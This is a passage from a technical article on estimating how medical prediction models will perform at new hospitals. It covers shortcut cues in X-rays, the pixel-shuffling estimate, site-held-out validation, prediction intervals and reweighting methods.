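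Sourget and colleagues measured both quantities on PadChest, a public dataset of chest X-rays. To measure availability, they trained networks on X-rays with the lungs covered. The networks did well on other covered X-rays. Even when a rectangle hid the whole lung area, the lowest AUROC for any of five conditions was 0.74.

For reliance, they trained networks on complete X-rays and covered parts of the image only during testing. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, some scores were close to chance or below it. This suggests that the networks relied heavily on things outside the lungs, although part of the fall may have come from showing them a kind of image they had never seen. (A later section discusses such tests of reliance.)

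The networks didn't rely only on shortcuts, either. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a prediction, on a network that detects enlarged hearts. The network used both the patient's pacemaker and the heart itself. A network can therefore rely partly on a shortcut, and we can't tell how much from the score of a separately trained network.

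### Why the scores do not subtract

Suppose a shortcut alone has an AUROC of 0.80 and the full model has 0.90. The formula predicts 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.60.

This is exactly right in one simple case. Among 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the shortcut might rank 60 pairs correctly and leave 40 to chance, for an expected 60 + 20 = 80 correct. The full model might rank 80 correctly and leave 20 to chance, for an expected 80 + 10 = 90. If the intended signal can rank only the 20 pairs that the shortcut could not, then without the shortcut the model ranks 20 correctly and leaves 80 to chance. That gives an expected 20 + 40 = 60 correct, or an AUROC of 0.60.

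But the disease could also be visible in pairs where the shortcut helps. The intended signal settled half of the 40 pairs that the shortcut left open. If it could also settle half of the other 60, the model would still settle 50 pairs without the shortcut, and its AUROC would be 0.75. The subtraction is wrong because it leaves out the 30 pairs that either signal could settle.

A slightly more realistic model gives a similar answer. Let the intended signal and the shortcut each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, both among sick patients and among healthy ones. Within each group, the two cues are independent. Write d′ for the distance between the sick and healthy averages, in standard deviations. For a single cue,

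AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random patients, and the difference between their values has a standard deviation of √2.

Let d′ be a for the intended signal and b for the shortcut. The best model adds the two cues, with weights a and b. Its sick and healthy averages are then a² + b² apart, and its standard deviation is √(a² + b²), so for the combined score

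d′ = √(a² + b²).

A source score of 0.90 gives √(a² + b²) of about 1.81, and a shortcut score of 0.80 gives b of about 1.19. This leaves about 1.37 for a, so the intended signal alone would score 0.83. The contributions again aren't additive, because the cues score 0.33 and 0.30 above chance separately but only 0.40 together.

In the target environment, the model keeps its weights while the shortcut changes. If the shortcut keeps the same spread but loses its relation to the disease, the averages are only a² apart. The combined d′ falls to a²/√(a² + b²), or about 1.03, and the AUROC falls to 0.77. If the shortcut reverses, so that it indicates health as strongly as it used to indicate disease, the averages are a² − b² apart and the AUROC is 0.57.

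| What happens to the shortcut in the target | External AUROC | Error of the estimate (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| It works as before | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| It works half as strongly | 0.84 | −0.24 |
| It is the same for every patient | 0.83 | −0.23 |
| It turns into noise | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| It reverses | 0.57 | +0.03 |

For the estimate to be exactly right here, the shortcut would have to reverse and keep about 86% of its strength.

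In this model, the estimate is correct or too low whenever the shortcut turns into noise. The loss in d′ is b²/√(a² + b²), which is at most b, and a given loss in d′ lowers AUROC less when AUROC is already high. The estimate is exact only if the original model had just one of the two cues to learn from.

The two-cue model also shows that the formula can rank models in the wrong order when reliance is lower than availability. Suppose a team trains a model that ignores the shortcut. Its source score is 0.83, and it would keep that score in the target. The shortcut is still in the data, so the shuffled-data score may well stay at 0.80, which would lower the estimate from 0.60 to 0.53. But if the shortcut turns into noise in the target, the true external score rises from 0.77 to 0.83. The ranking error would not occur if the team's fix also stopped the shuffled model from learning the shortcut,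 as randomly changing the brightness of every training image might.

### An empirical correction

If the two-cue model described the medical data well, the published estimates should have been far too low, but on average they were too low by only 0.04.

We can check this more directly by replacing the subtraction with the formula that the two-cue model implies when shortcuts turn into noise. If z_S and z_D are the values for which Φ gives the source score and the shuffled-data score, the predicted external score is

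Φ(z_S − z_D²/z_S).

We applied this formula to the 11 published pairs, using the rounded scores. The mean absolute error, averaged by source dataset, was about 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the subtraction. The predictions were too high for every pair except the ECGs. For the COVID-19 X-rays, the formula predicts 0.98, but the measured score was 0.64. Even completely reversing the shortcut would have lowered the prediction only to 0.96.

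So the formula with the better derivation makes worse predictions. Real models lose more performance in new environments than it predicts from the shuffled-data score. They may give shortcuts too much weight, they may use shortcuts that shuffling destroys, or the new environment may be harder for other reasons. The subtraction removes too much for the shortcuts it can detect, which seems to roughly offset the losses it can't detect. This explanation is uncertain, because real cues are neither normally distributed nor independent, and several of the published scores are averages over different diseases. Even so, the small errors in the original study are not evidence that all five premises hold.

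The subtraction is best seen as an empirical correction. It worked fairly well on 11 pairs, but it has no general derivation, so the two kinds of error may not balance in the next dataset. The estimate was usually too low, but it isn't a safe lower limit on performance. Ong Ly and colleagues say that it is "not a strict lower bound", and the measured score was below the estimate for both the COVID-19 X-rays and the discharge summaries.

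### Shortcuts that shuffling destroys

The clearest way for the estimate to be too high is for the original model to use a shortcut that the shuffled model can't detect. For example, a model can learn to identify a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance on two public X-ray datasets, CheXpert and NIH, got worse when the researchers excluded images with drains.

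Shuffling might not reveal a drain. Ong Ly and colleagues say that it can detect visible objects such as rulers or ECG leads if they change the histogram. But a drain 3 pixels wide and 150 pixels long would cover less than half a percent of a 320 by 320 pixel image, the size they used, and ordinary differences between patients could easily hide such a small change. The patient's position, another shortcut, reported in models that detect COVID-19, might hardly affect the histogram.

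*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) distinguishes diffuse shortcuts, such as noise spread evenly over an image, from localised ones, such as a red square. Diffuse shortcuts emerge in a network's earlier layers and localised ones in its later layers. Pixel shuffling is well suited to cues that change the brightness of the whole image, but it can miss localised cues, as well as diffuse ones, such as blur, that depend on how neighbouring pixels relate.

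The photo experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. Shuffling individual pixels lowered their network's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but shuffling tiles of 16 by 16 pixels left it close to the 82.0% reached on intact photos. A network given only the fine detail in the photos, with the broad areas of light and dark filtered out, reached 79.2%. Many of the cues that distinguish the collections are therefore in small patches of texture, which pixel shuffling destroys.

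Not all of those cues are traces of cameras or file compression. Zeng and colleagues also passed the photos through a network that compresses and rebuilds images. This should remove many such traces, but accuracy fell only to 77.4%. They concluded that differences in what the photos show probably matter more. Hospital X-rays all show much the same thing, so the balance between texture and brightness could be quite different for them.

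Shuffling larger tiles would preserve more of these shortcuts, but it would also preserve more of the disease and so satisfy the first premise less well. The choice of tile size is therefore a compromise that depends on the disease. Interstitial lung disease, for instance, shows up on CT scans partly as a fine pattern of scarring, which would fit inside a small tile.

Changes unrelated to shortcuts also affect the external score. Ong Ly and colleagues noticed that their X-ray models generalised more easily to the NIH dataset than to the others, and suggested that its cases might be less complex. Easier cases at an external hospital can raise a model's score even if some of its shortcuts stop working there. The score can also fall for a model that uses no shortcuts, if the hospital's doctors define a disease differently.

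### Covering the lungs instead

For shortcuts that shuffling misses, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest a different bias transform, such as covering the lungs. This would preserve text markers, image edges, drains outside the lungs and the texture around the lungs.

We can check this roughly using results from Sourget and colleagues. On PadChest, the scores for fluid around the lungs were between 0.85 and 0.93 whichever part of the X-ray was covered. The source score and the lungs-covered score therefore differ by at most 0.08, so the estimate could be no higher than 0.58. The networks trained on complete X-rays scored 0.72 on NIH images, so by our calculation the estimate would have been at least 0.14 too low.

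This fits the problem of overlap, since a network can do well using either part of the image. It could also mean that covering the lungs had not removed the disease. The fluid collects at the edge of the lungs, where a tight mask may leave some of it visible, and the heart stays visible when only the lungs are covered. When Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident images with the relevant area hidden, the resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. A trained person would therefore not recognise most of what the networks used as disease.

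The networks trained without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on the NIH images, which somewhat supports the premise that the surviving cues fail elsewhere. However, the test images were complete X-rays, which the networks had never seen in training, so the presence of lungs may partly explain the low scores.

Masking also lacks the main convenience of shuffling, because someone has to know where the disease appears and a program has to outline that area in thousands of images. The outline can itself be a cue, which is one reason Sourget and colleagues also used rectangles. If two transforms give different estimates, the original paper has no rule for combining them, and subtracting both shortcut scores would count some shortcuts twice.

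The choice of mask made a large difference to the estimate in a second experiment, on glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. The source score was 0.68 and the measured external score was 0.65. Networks trained with the disc covered along its outline scored 0.58, and those trained with a rectangle over it scored 0.44. The formula estimates an external score of 0.60 from the first mask and 0.74 from the second, which is higher than the source score. Treating the 0.44 as chance would lower the second estimate to 0.68.

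A mask can also leave a shortcut visible. The size of the optic disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on images that showed only the disc, then enlarged the visible area slightly, only in the glaucoma images. The AUROC rose to 1.0, so the networks were responding to size. Networks trained with the disc covered along its outline also scored higher when the researchers enlarged the covered area in the glaucoma images, up to a point. This mask hides the disc but shows its size, so the formula can subtract something for this shortcut. The formula would subtract nothing for a cue that lies wholly inside the disc and doesn't affect its outline, because the mask hides that cue along with the disease.

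## Holding out one internal environment at a time

A team with data from several hospitals can directly test how well its models generalize between them by leaving each one out of training in turn. This approach needs data from several environments and a record of which one each case came from, while the shuffling estimate needs only one environment.

### The procedure

Clinical statisticians call the method internal–external cross-validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, describe these steps:

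1. Build a model on all the data. This is the model that people will use.
2. Leave out one environment, such as a hospital or a region, and repeat the same model-building steps on the rest.
3. Score the new model on the environment left out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each environment has been left out once.

With five hospitals, this produces six models. The team keeps the first and uses the other five only for their scores.

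Collins and colleagues give the example of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which adults with COVID-19 will get worse. Its developers had data on 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. When they left out each region in turn and tested the model on it, the AUROC was always between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that the model would perform similarly in another part of the UK, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in another country.

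The held-out environment has to stay out of every step, including those that don't use labels. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) audited a program for detecting autism with a reported accuracy of 0.999. Most of that accuracy came from questionnaires whose "diagnosis" was just a cutoff on the total score. But the program also used the held-out site to decide which version of the network to keep, and used that site's brain scans to correct for differences between scanners.

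Ubaida and colleagues measured the effect of the scanner correction on 871 people from 17 sites. Including the held-out site's unlabelled scans raised the AUROC by 0.031 for one model and 0.024 for another, but produced no clear gain for the other three.

The same problem arises in farming. *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments* (2025) criticises crop studies that leave out one environment but give the model the conditions recorded there, which someone choosing a crop variety for next year wouldn't have.

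### What changes when whole sites are held out

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied tumour slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that many hospitals contributed to. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a network could identify which hospital a slide came from with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer.

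The researchers trained networks to predict 58 features, such as mutations, tumour stage and the patient's ancestry, and tested them with two kinds of three-fold cross-validation. One divided the slides without regard to hospital, while the other kept each hospital's slides in a single fold and so held out one group of hospitals at a time. They chose the groups with an optimisation program that kept the share of patients with each feature as even as possible across folds.

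Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that seemed predictable in the ordinary test, 51 scored lower and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUROC for predicting ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. Features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, changed little. One would expect this pattern if many of the networks had been recognising hospitals.

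The result is less certain for any single feature. Some of the mutations were rare, so their scores could have fallen by chance, and the method can also penalise a real biological link that appears at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues point out that only outside data can rule out cues common to the whole collection.

Zech and colleagues tested more directly whether differences between hospitals cause the problem. They built five sets of X-rays from 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the two hospitals changed.

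| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on the balanced set had the lowest internal score and the highest external score. Selecting by internal score would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana.

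Holding out one hospital would not necessarily have caught this, because there were only two. The test model would have trained on a single hospital, so it couldn't have learned to tell hospitals apart, whereas the final model, trained on both, could. With three or more hospitals, each test model still trains on a mixture, and its performance on the left-out hospital can show whether training on that mixture did any harm.

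The drop in accuracy from holding out sites varies a lot. *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* found a balanced accuracy of 78.2% on held-out sites and 85.6% when every site was in the training data. In *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning*, accuracy was 66.2% with sites held out and 67.8% without. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives*, a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, found no drop. Its average accuracy was 76.5% on the five held-out sites that had both patients and healthy controls, and 74.8% in ordinary cross-validation.

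A model can also fail on new data for reasons unrelated to the site. In *Complexity of resting cortical activity predicts neurophysiological responses to theta-burst stimulation*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2026) used recordings of resting brain activity to predict whether magnetic stimulation would make part of the brain more or less excitable. Their two groups of volunteers, 40 people in all, came from the same medical centre.

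In the cross-cohort test, a model trained on one group and tested on the other had an AUROC of 0.61, down from 0.80 in cross-validation. In the cross-subject test, a model was trained on half the people from both groups and tested on the rest, and the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.51. If differences between the groups had caused the first drop, the second test should have been easier.

One likely reason is that the response was unstable. On average, only about half of the volunteers responded in the same direction on two visits. The comparison is also rough, because the two tests used different models and measured the response over different time windows, and their confidence intervals overlap. Ning and colleagues leave open whether a bias common to both groups contributed.

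### From five scores to a sixth

Suppose a team has five sites, and the models score 0.74, 0.78, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.77 on the sites left out. The mean, 0.76, is the obvious estimate for a sixth site. The standard deviation, s, is 0.042.

If site scores follow a normal distribution, and the sixth site comes from the same population of sites as the first five, then a 95% prediction interval for its score is

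mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of sites and t comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five sites, t is 2.78, so the interval is 0.76 ± 0.13, or about 0.63 to 0.89.

The 1 under the square root allows for the sixth site's own distance from the mean, and the 1/n allows for error in the mean. Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval for the mean, here 0.71 to 0.81. Papers often report only the confidence interval, which is too narrow to predict the score at any one site.

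The prediction interval is wider than the range of the five scores because five sites give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between sites. With the same mean and standard deviation, three sites would give an interval of 0.55 to 0.97, and 20 sites would give 0.67 to 0.85. Adding more sites could narrow it only slightly further, to about 0.68 to 0.84, because the scores would still vary from site to site.

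The most important assumption is that the target environment comes from the same population as the internal ones. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of models that predict heart disease, says that its prediction intervals apply to future studies comparable to those it included. If the five sites are all large teaching hospitals, a sixth teaching hospital may well be comparable, but a rural clinic may not be. The formula gives both the same interval, and the five scores can't show which one it fits. The five sites are also unlikely to be a random sample of teaching hospitals, because hospitals that share data have usually chosen to do so.

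### What the interval leaves out

The formula treats each site's score as exact, although each is a measurement on a limited number of patients. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* uses a random-effects model, which separates this sampling error from real differences between sites:

Y_k ~ Normal(μ_k, σ_k²)
μ_k ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here Y_k is the measured score at site k, μ_k is the score it would have with unlimited patients, σ_k is the sampling error, and τ is the spread of the true scores. If each score in the example had a sampling error of 0.03, about half the variance between the five scores would be noise. The spread of the true scores would then be 0.029 instead of 0.042, and the interval for the sixth site's true score would narrow to about 0.66 to 0.86. A score measured on a few patients at the sixth site could still fall well outside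 that interval.

The five scores are also not independent, because any two of the models share three of their four training sites. Leinonen and colleagues note that this kind of dependence makes it hard to derive confidence intervals from cross-validation.

The test models also differ from the final model in that they learn from four sites instead of five. Leinonen and colleagues expect this to make the estimate a little too low, especially when there are few sites. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, a study of epilepsy diagnosis, supports this, since performance on the left-out site improved as the researchers added training sites.

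AUROC can't go above 1, so its distribution across sites is often lopsided. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* found in simulations that the logit, ln(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), is usually closer to a normal distribution. For the five sites, calculating the interval on the logit scale and converting back gives 0.62 to 0.87, only slightly different from the interval calculated on AUROC directly.

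The choice of scale matters more when scores vary widely. *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets* tested a model for oral cancer by leaving out each of four datasets in turn, and the AUROCs were 0.54, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.81. By our calculation, the simple formula gives an interval of 0.22 to 1.33, which is impossible at the upper end because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The logit version gives 0.17 to 0.99, which is possible but too wide to be useful.

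That study also shows why AUROC alone may not be enough. On the largest dataset, the model had an AUROC of 0.81 but detected only 15% of the cancers. It still ranked patients fairly well, but the cutoff it had learned from the other datasets was wrong for this one. Leaving out the largest dataset also left only 84 samples for training, so this was a harsher test than the final model would face.

A better formula can't make up for having few sites. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* warns that standard methods have produced prediction intervals with poor coverage when studies are few or vary in size, meaning a "95%" interval may not contain the new result 95% of the time.

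### Comparisons with external scores

Researchers can check the method by setting aside one environment, estimating the model's performance from the others, and comparing the estimate with the actual score on the one set aside. Leinonen and colleagues did this with 103,438 ECGs from five sources. They used each source once as the target and made two estimates from the other four, one using random folds and one leaving out a source at a time.

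The table shows the errors in AUROC, averaged over diagnoses. A positive mean error again indicates overestimation, and the root-mean-square error measures the typical size of the errors regardless of sign.

| Model | Mean error, random folds | Mean error, sources held out | Root-mean-square error, random folds | Root-mean-square error, sources held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
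| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | less than +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Holding out sources removed most of the optimism, but it improved individual estimates much less. For the residual network, the mean error was almost zero, but the typical error was still 0.137. These figures are uncertain because there were only five targets.

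Two X-ray studies allow a rougher check of this method, although neither was designed to test it. In the study by Zech and colleagues, a network trained at the NIH scored 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.717 at the NIH. Averaging the two gives a held-out estimate of 0.706. The network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.815 in Indiana, so by our calculation the estimate was 0.11 too low, while the ordinary internal score of 0.931 was 0.12 too high. A prediction interval based on the two hospitals would run from 0.46 to 0.95, which covers almost any result.

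The results of Ong Ly and colleagues are more encouraging. The networks trained in Boston and at Stanford scored 0.73 and 0.77 at each other's hospitals, so the held-out estimate for a network trained on both is the average, 0.75. That network scored 0.77 on the NIH images, so the held-out estimate was off by 0.02 and the shuffling estimate by 0.05. This is only one case, and a hospital with only its own data could not have made the held-out estimate.

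There is little recent evidence. Ubaida and colleagues' best single brain-scan model had an AUROC of 0.679 with sites held out, and they report that performance held up on an external cohort they had set aside. They contrast this with an earlier autism challenge, in which the best entries scored about 0.80 on hidden data but 0.72 at an external site added after the challenge closed.

### Using environment labels to find stable cues

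A team can also use environment labels during training. Invariance methods search for cues that relate to the diagnosis in the same way in every internal environment, assuming that such cues are more likely to work in a new one. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed a statistical version in 2016, and Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea for neural networks in 2019.

Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients. A model can use two yes-or-no cues, a shadow on the lung and a mark left by the scanner. The shadow agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of patients at both hospitals, while the mark agrees for 90% at one and 70% at the other. Within each hospital, these rates are the same for sick and healthy patients, and whether one cue is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. Comparing the hospitals shows that the shadow is the stable cue.

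Suppose nobody recorded which hospital each patient came from. In the pooled data, each cue agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. Of every 100 patients, both cues are right for 64, only the shadow for 16, only the mark for 16, and neither for 4. These numbers would be the same if the mark were the stable cue and the shadow the variable one, so no method could identify the stable cue from the pooled data.

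It is impossible in general to identify the environments or the stable cues from pooled data alone. *ZIN* (2022) therefore uses extra information about each case, such as the date of a scan. It uses this information to find the grouping of cases that makes unstable cues easiest to spot, then trains a model to work well across all the groups. The paper also derives conditions that are necessary and sufficient, in a fairly general setting, for this method to identify the stable cues.

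Even with perfect labels, an invariance method can only reject cues whose reliability varies between the internal environments. If the scanner mark had been right for 80% of patients at both hospitals, it would have looked as stable as the shadow. These methods also produce a model but don't estimate its external score, so the team would still need to hold out environments to test it.

*Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) instead uses the differences between environments. For each new case, it averages the predictions suited to the different training environments, giving more weight to environments where such a case would be more likely. This could help at a new hospital that resembles some of the training hospitals, but at a hospital unlike any of them, the result would still be an average of predictions made for the training hospitals.

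## Reweighting internal data to stand for another environment

A team with data from only one hospital can estimate how a model would perform elsewhere by changing how much each of its own cases counts. To choose the weights, it needs either some published facts about the target hospital's patients or an assumption about which parts of the data may shift and by how much.

### Changing the mix of patients

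Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients are young and 30% are old, and a model is right for 90% of the young patients and 70% of the old ones. Its internal accuracy is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84. If 60% of patients at the target hospital are old and the model's accuracy within each age group stays the same, its overall accuracy there is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.78.

Weighting gives the same answer. Each old patient counts 0.6/0.3 = 2 times, and each young patient counts 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 times. In general, let p(x) and q(x) be how common an input x is in the source and in the target. The accuracy in the target is then

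M(f, Q) = E_P[(q(x)/p(x)) · 1{f(x) = y}],

where E_P is an average over source cases and 1{f(x) = y} is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give two conditions for this kind of formula to hold. The first is covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes between environments but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The second is overlap of support, meaning that every kind of input found in the target can also occur in the source. The model doesn't have to be good, because the formula measures its errors whatever they are.

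Weighting by age alone requires a stronger assumption than covariate shift. Within each age group, the target's patients must resemble the source's in everything else that affects the model's errors. If old patients at the target are sicker than those at the source, the model's accuracy for them may not be 0.70.

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target environment must also occur in the internal data, because weights can't make up for missing cases. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives the example of emergency department data, which can't show how a model will perform in intensive care because some events there never happen in an emergency department. The reverse isn't required, since internal cases with no counterpart in the target can be given a weight of zero.

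Overlap can also exist but be too small to be useful. The effective size of a weighted sample is usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, when the weights add up to 1. With 300 old patients among 1,000, the weighted sample is about as informative as 700 unweighted patients. With only 10 old patients, those 10 would carry 60% of the weight, and the sample would be about as informative as 28 unweighted patients.

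If unlabeled patient records from the target are available, a team can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source patients from target patients. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses individual data in this setting to estimate how a lung cancer model, built on data from a screening trial, would perform among everyone eligible for screening in the United States. But privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing records, even when they can publish averages. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) addresses that situation, but it estimates the average outcome in the target, not a model's performance.

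### Matching published statistics

Medical papers usually include a table of patient characteristics, often with separate columns for patients who had the outcome and those who did not. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) use such a table from the target environment. They look for weights that make the internal patients' statistics match the table, then measure the model's performance on the weighted patients.

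Let φ(x_i, y_i) be the list of characteristics in the table for internal patient i, and let μ be the target's averages. The method chooses the weights w_i that maximise

H(w) = −Σ w_i log w_i

subject to

Σ w_i φ(x_i, y_i) = μ, Σ w_i = 1 and w_i ≥ 0.

H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. The solution has the form w_i ∝ exp(ν · φ(x_i, y_i)), where ν has one number per statistic, so the program finds only a few dozen numbers even with millions of patients. To compute an AUROC, it weights each pair of one sick and one healthy patient by the product of their weights.

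Without the preference for equal weights, matching the target's age mix would allow any accuracy estimate from 0 to 1. Of 1,000 patients in the age example, the model is right about 630 young and 210 old patients and wrong about 70 young and 90 old ones. To reproduce a target with 60% old patients, a program could put all the weight on the patients the model gets wrong, for an accuracy of 0, or on those it gets right, for an accuracy of 1. Maximising entropy gives everyone in an age group the same weight, which leads to an estimate of 0.78.

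El-Hay and Yanover assume that the target distribution is similar to the distribution closest to the internal data among all those that fit the published figures. They call this the proximity assumption and expect it to be more plausible when the published figures are more detailed.

The method therefore needs a little outside information. If the table separates patients with and without the outcome, someone at the target has already recorded outcomes, even though the team never sees them for individual patients. With this information, the method can handle some changes that the covariate shift assumption rules out, because the weights can also reproduce changes in how a characteristic relates to the outcome.

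### How accurate the estimates were

El-Hay and Yanover first tested this on simulated patients with ten features, two of which directly affected the outcome. In the simulated target, one feature's effect fell from 1 to 0.2 and the other's from 1 to 0.8. The weights matched every feature's mean and variance to the target's, separately for patients with and without the outcome. With 5,000 patients, the AUROC fell from about 0.84 in the source to 0.73 in the target, and the estimate was off by 0.011 on average. The average error rose to 0.043 when there were also strong changes in the correlations between features, which the published statistics did not include.

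They then used British primary care records to predict surgery or death in people with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. They trained models on patients in England and estimated the AUROC for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They also split the English patients by age, leaving age out of the features partly to preserve overlap. The estimates were generally close to the measured scores, and across countries they were much more accurate than the internal score.

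The results were more mixed with truly separate databases. El-Hay and Yanover estimated how three existing scores for stroke risk would perform among women with an irregular heartbeat. For one of the scores, ATRIA, the estimate's confidence interval included the published AUROC in three of six databases, and in two others the estimate was closer to it than the internal AUROC was. Matching patient characteristics can't correct for differences in how the outcome is defined. British primary care records, for example, may not show strokes in patients who died, so the researchers counted deaths as strokes in the internal data.

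El-Hay, Reps and Yanover ran a larger test in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, using five American databases of people taking medication for major depression, each with 0.2 to 3.3 million people. The models predicted who would have a first fracture, seizure, gastrointestinal bleed, bout of diarrhoea or bout of insomnia within a year. For each outcome, they trained models on each database and estimated their performance on the other four, which makes 100 combinations for each type of model.

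One type of model used only age and sex, while the other added 84 items of medical history. For each model, the researchers matched only the characteristics it used. The estimated AUROC was closer to the measured AUROC than the internal AUROC was for most of the larger models, but it was sometimes further away for the age-and-sex models.

Poor overlap may explain some of those failures. In one database, 97.2% of people were 65 or older, compared with 0.7% in another. The program looks for signs of poor overlap before it calculates weights, then checks whether any characteristic still differs from the target by more than 0.1 standard deviations. For some of the pairs where the age-and-sex estimate was poor, the larger model failed these checks and the program gave no estimate. El-Hay and colleagues suggest that these databases differed in ways not captured by age and sex alone. The good results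 for the larger models therefore cover only the pairs that passed the checks.

The estimates of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), were very accurate for both types of model. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because each outcome occurred in only 0.3% to 5% of people, and for rare outcomes the Brier score depends mostly on the outcome's frequency. For example, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk of something that happens to 1% of people has a Brier score of 0.0099, even though it can't distinguish people at higher risk from people at lower risk. So if the weights reproduce the target's outcome rate, as they can in the original method, that is almost enough by itself to make the Brier estimate accurate.

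El-Hay and colleagues still expect models to need real external validation eventually. They recommend the method for comparing candidate models and ruling out poor ones early.

### Finding the worst subpopulation

A team with no figures from the target environment can still estimate how bad the model's score could get if the data shifted by a limited amount. Subbaswamy and colleagues do this by finding the subset of internal data, of a chosen size, on which the model performs worst.

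In the age example, the worst 40% of cases by age group consists of all the old patients, who make up 30% of the total, and enough young ones to supply the other 10%. Accuracy on this subset is (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.90)/0.40 = 0.75.

If accuracy within each age group stays the same, the model scores at least 0.75 on any target where neither age group is more than 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as common as at the source, which includes every target with up to 75% old patients. The worst 50% of cases are 60% old and the model scores 0.78 on them, both the same as for the target above.

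The team has to select patients by age, not by whether the model got them wrong. If it could pick individual errors, the worst 400 of the 1,000 patients would include all 160 errors, and accuracy would be 0.60. That would mostly show that the model makes mistakes, which the team already knew.

The full method also lets the team keep part of the data fixed. The team divides the variables into a set Z, whose distribution must stay the same, a set W, whose distribution given Z may change, and the rest. To study a change in how often doctors order a blood test, W would be whether a patient had the test, and Z would be the patient's age and other characteristics. For a share k of the data (1 − α in the original paper), the worst-case loss is

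R_k = max_h (1/k) E_P[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)], subject to E_P[h(W, Z) | Z] = k.

Here μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss for given values of W and Z, and h, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of those cases to include. The constraint makes the selection take the same share of patients at every value of Z, so if Z includes age, the selection can't raise the loss just by choosing older patients.

In the age example, W is age and Z is empty. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, μ is 0.10 for the young and 0.30 for the old. The worst 40% has h = 1 for the old and h = 1/7 for the young, which gives R = 0.25, or an accuracy of 0.75.

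With many variables, μ is unknown, so the program trains a second model to predict the loss. It trains this model on separate folds of the data, then uses the actual losses in the selected cases to correct for errors in its predictions. The estimate gets noisier as k shrinks, and it can miss small groups of patients with high losses if the second model smooths over them.

A team can also choose the lowest score it would accept and find the smallest subpopulation size that still guarantees that score. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) calls this size a certificate of robustness. In the age example, the certificate for a minimum accuracy of 0.75 is 40%.

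### The sepsis experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, and they kept 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They fixed the distribution of demographics and disease and let decisions about ordering a laboratory test vary.

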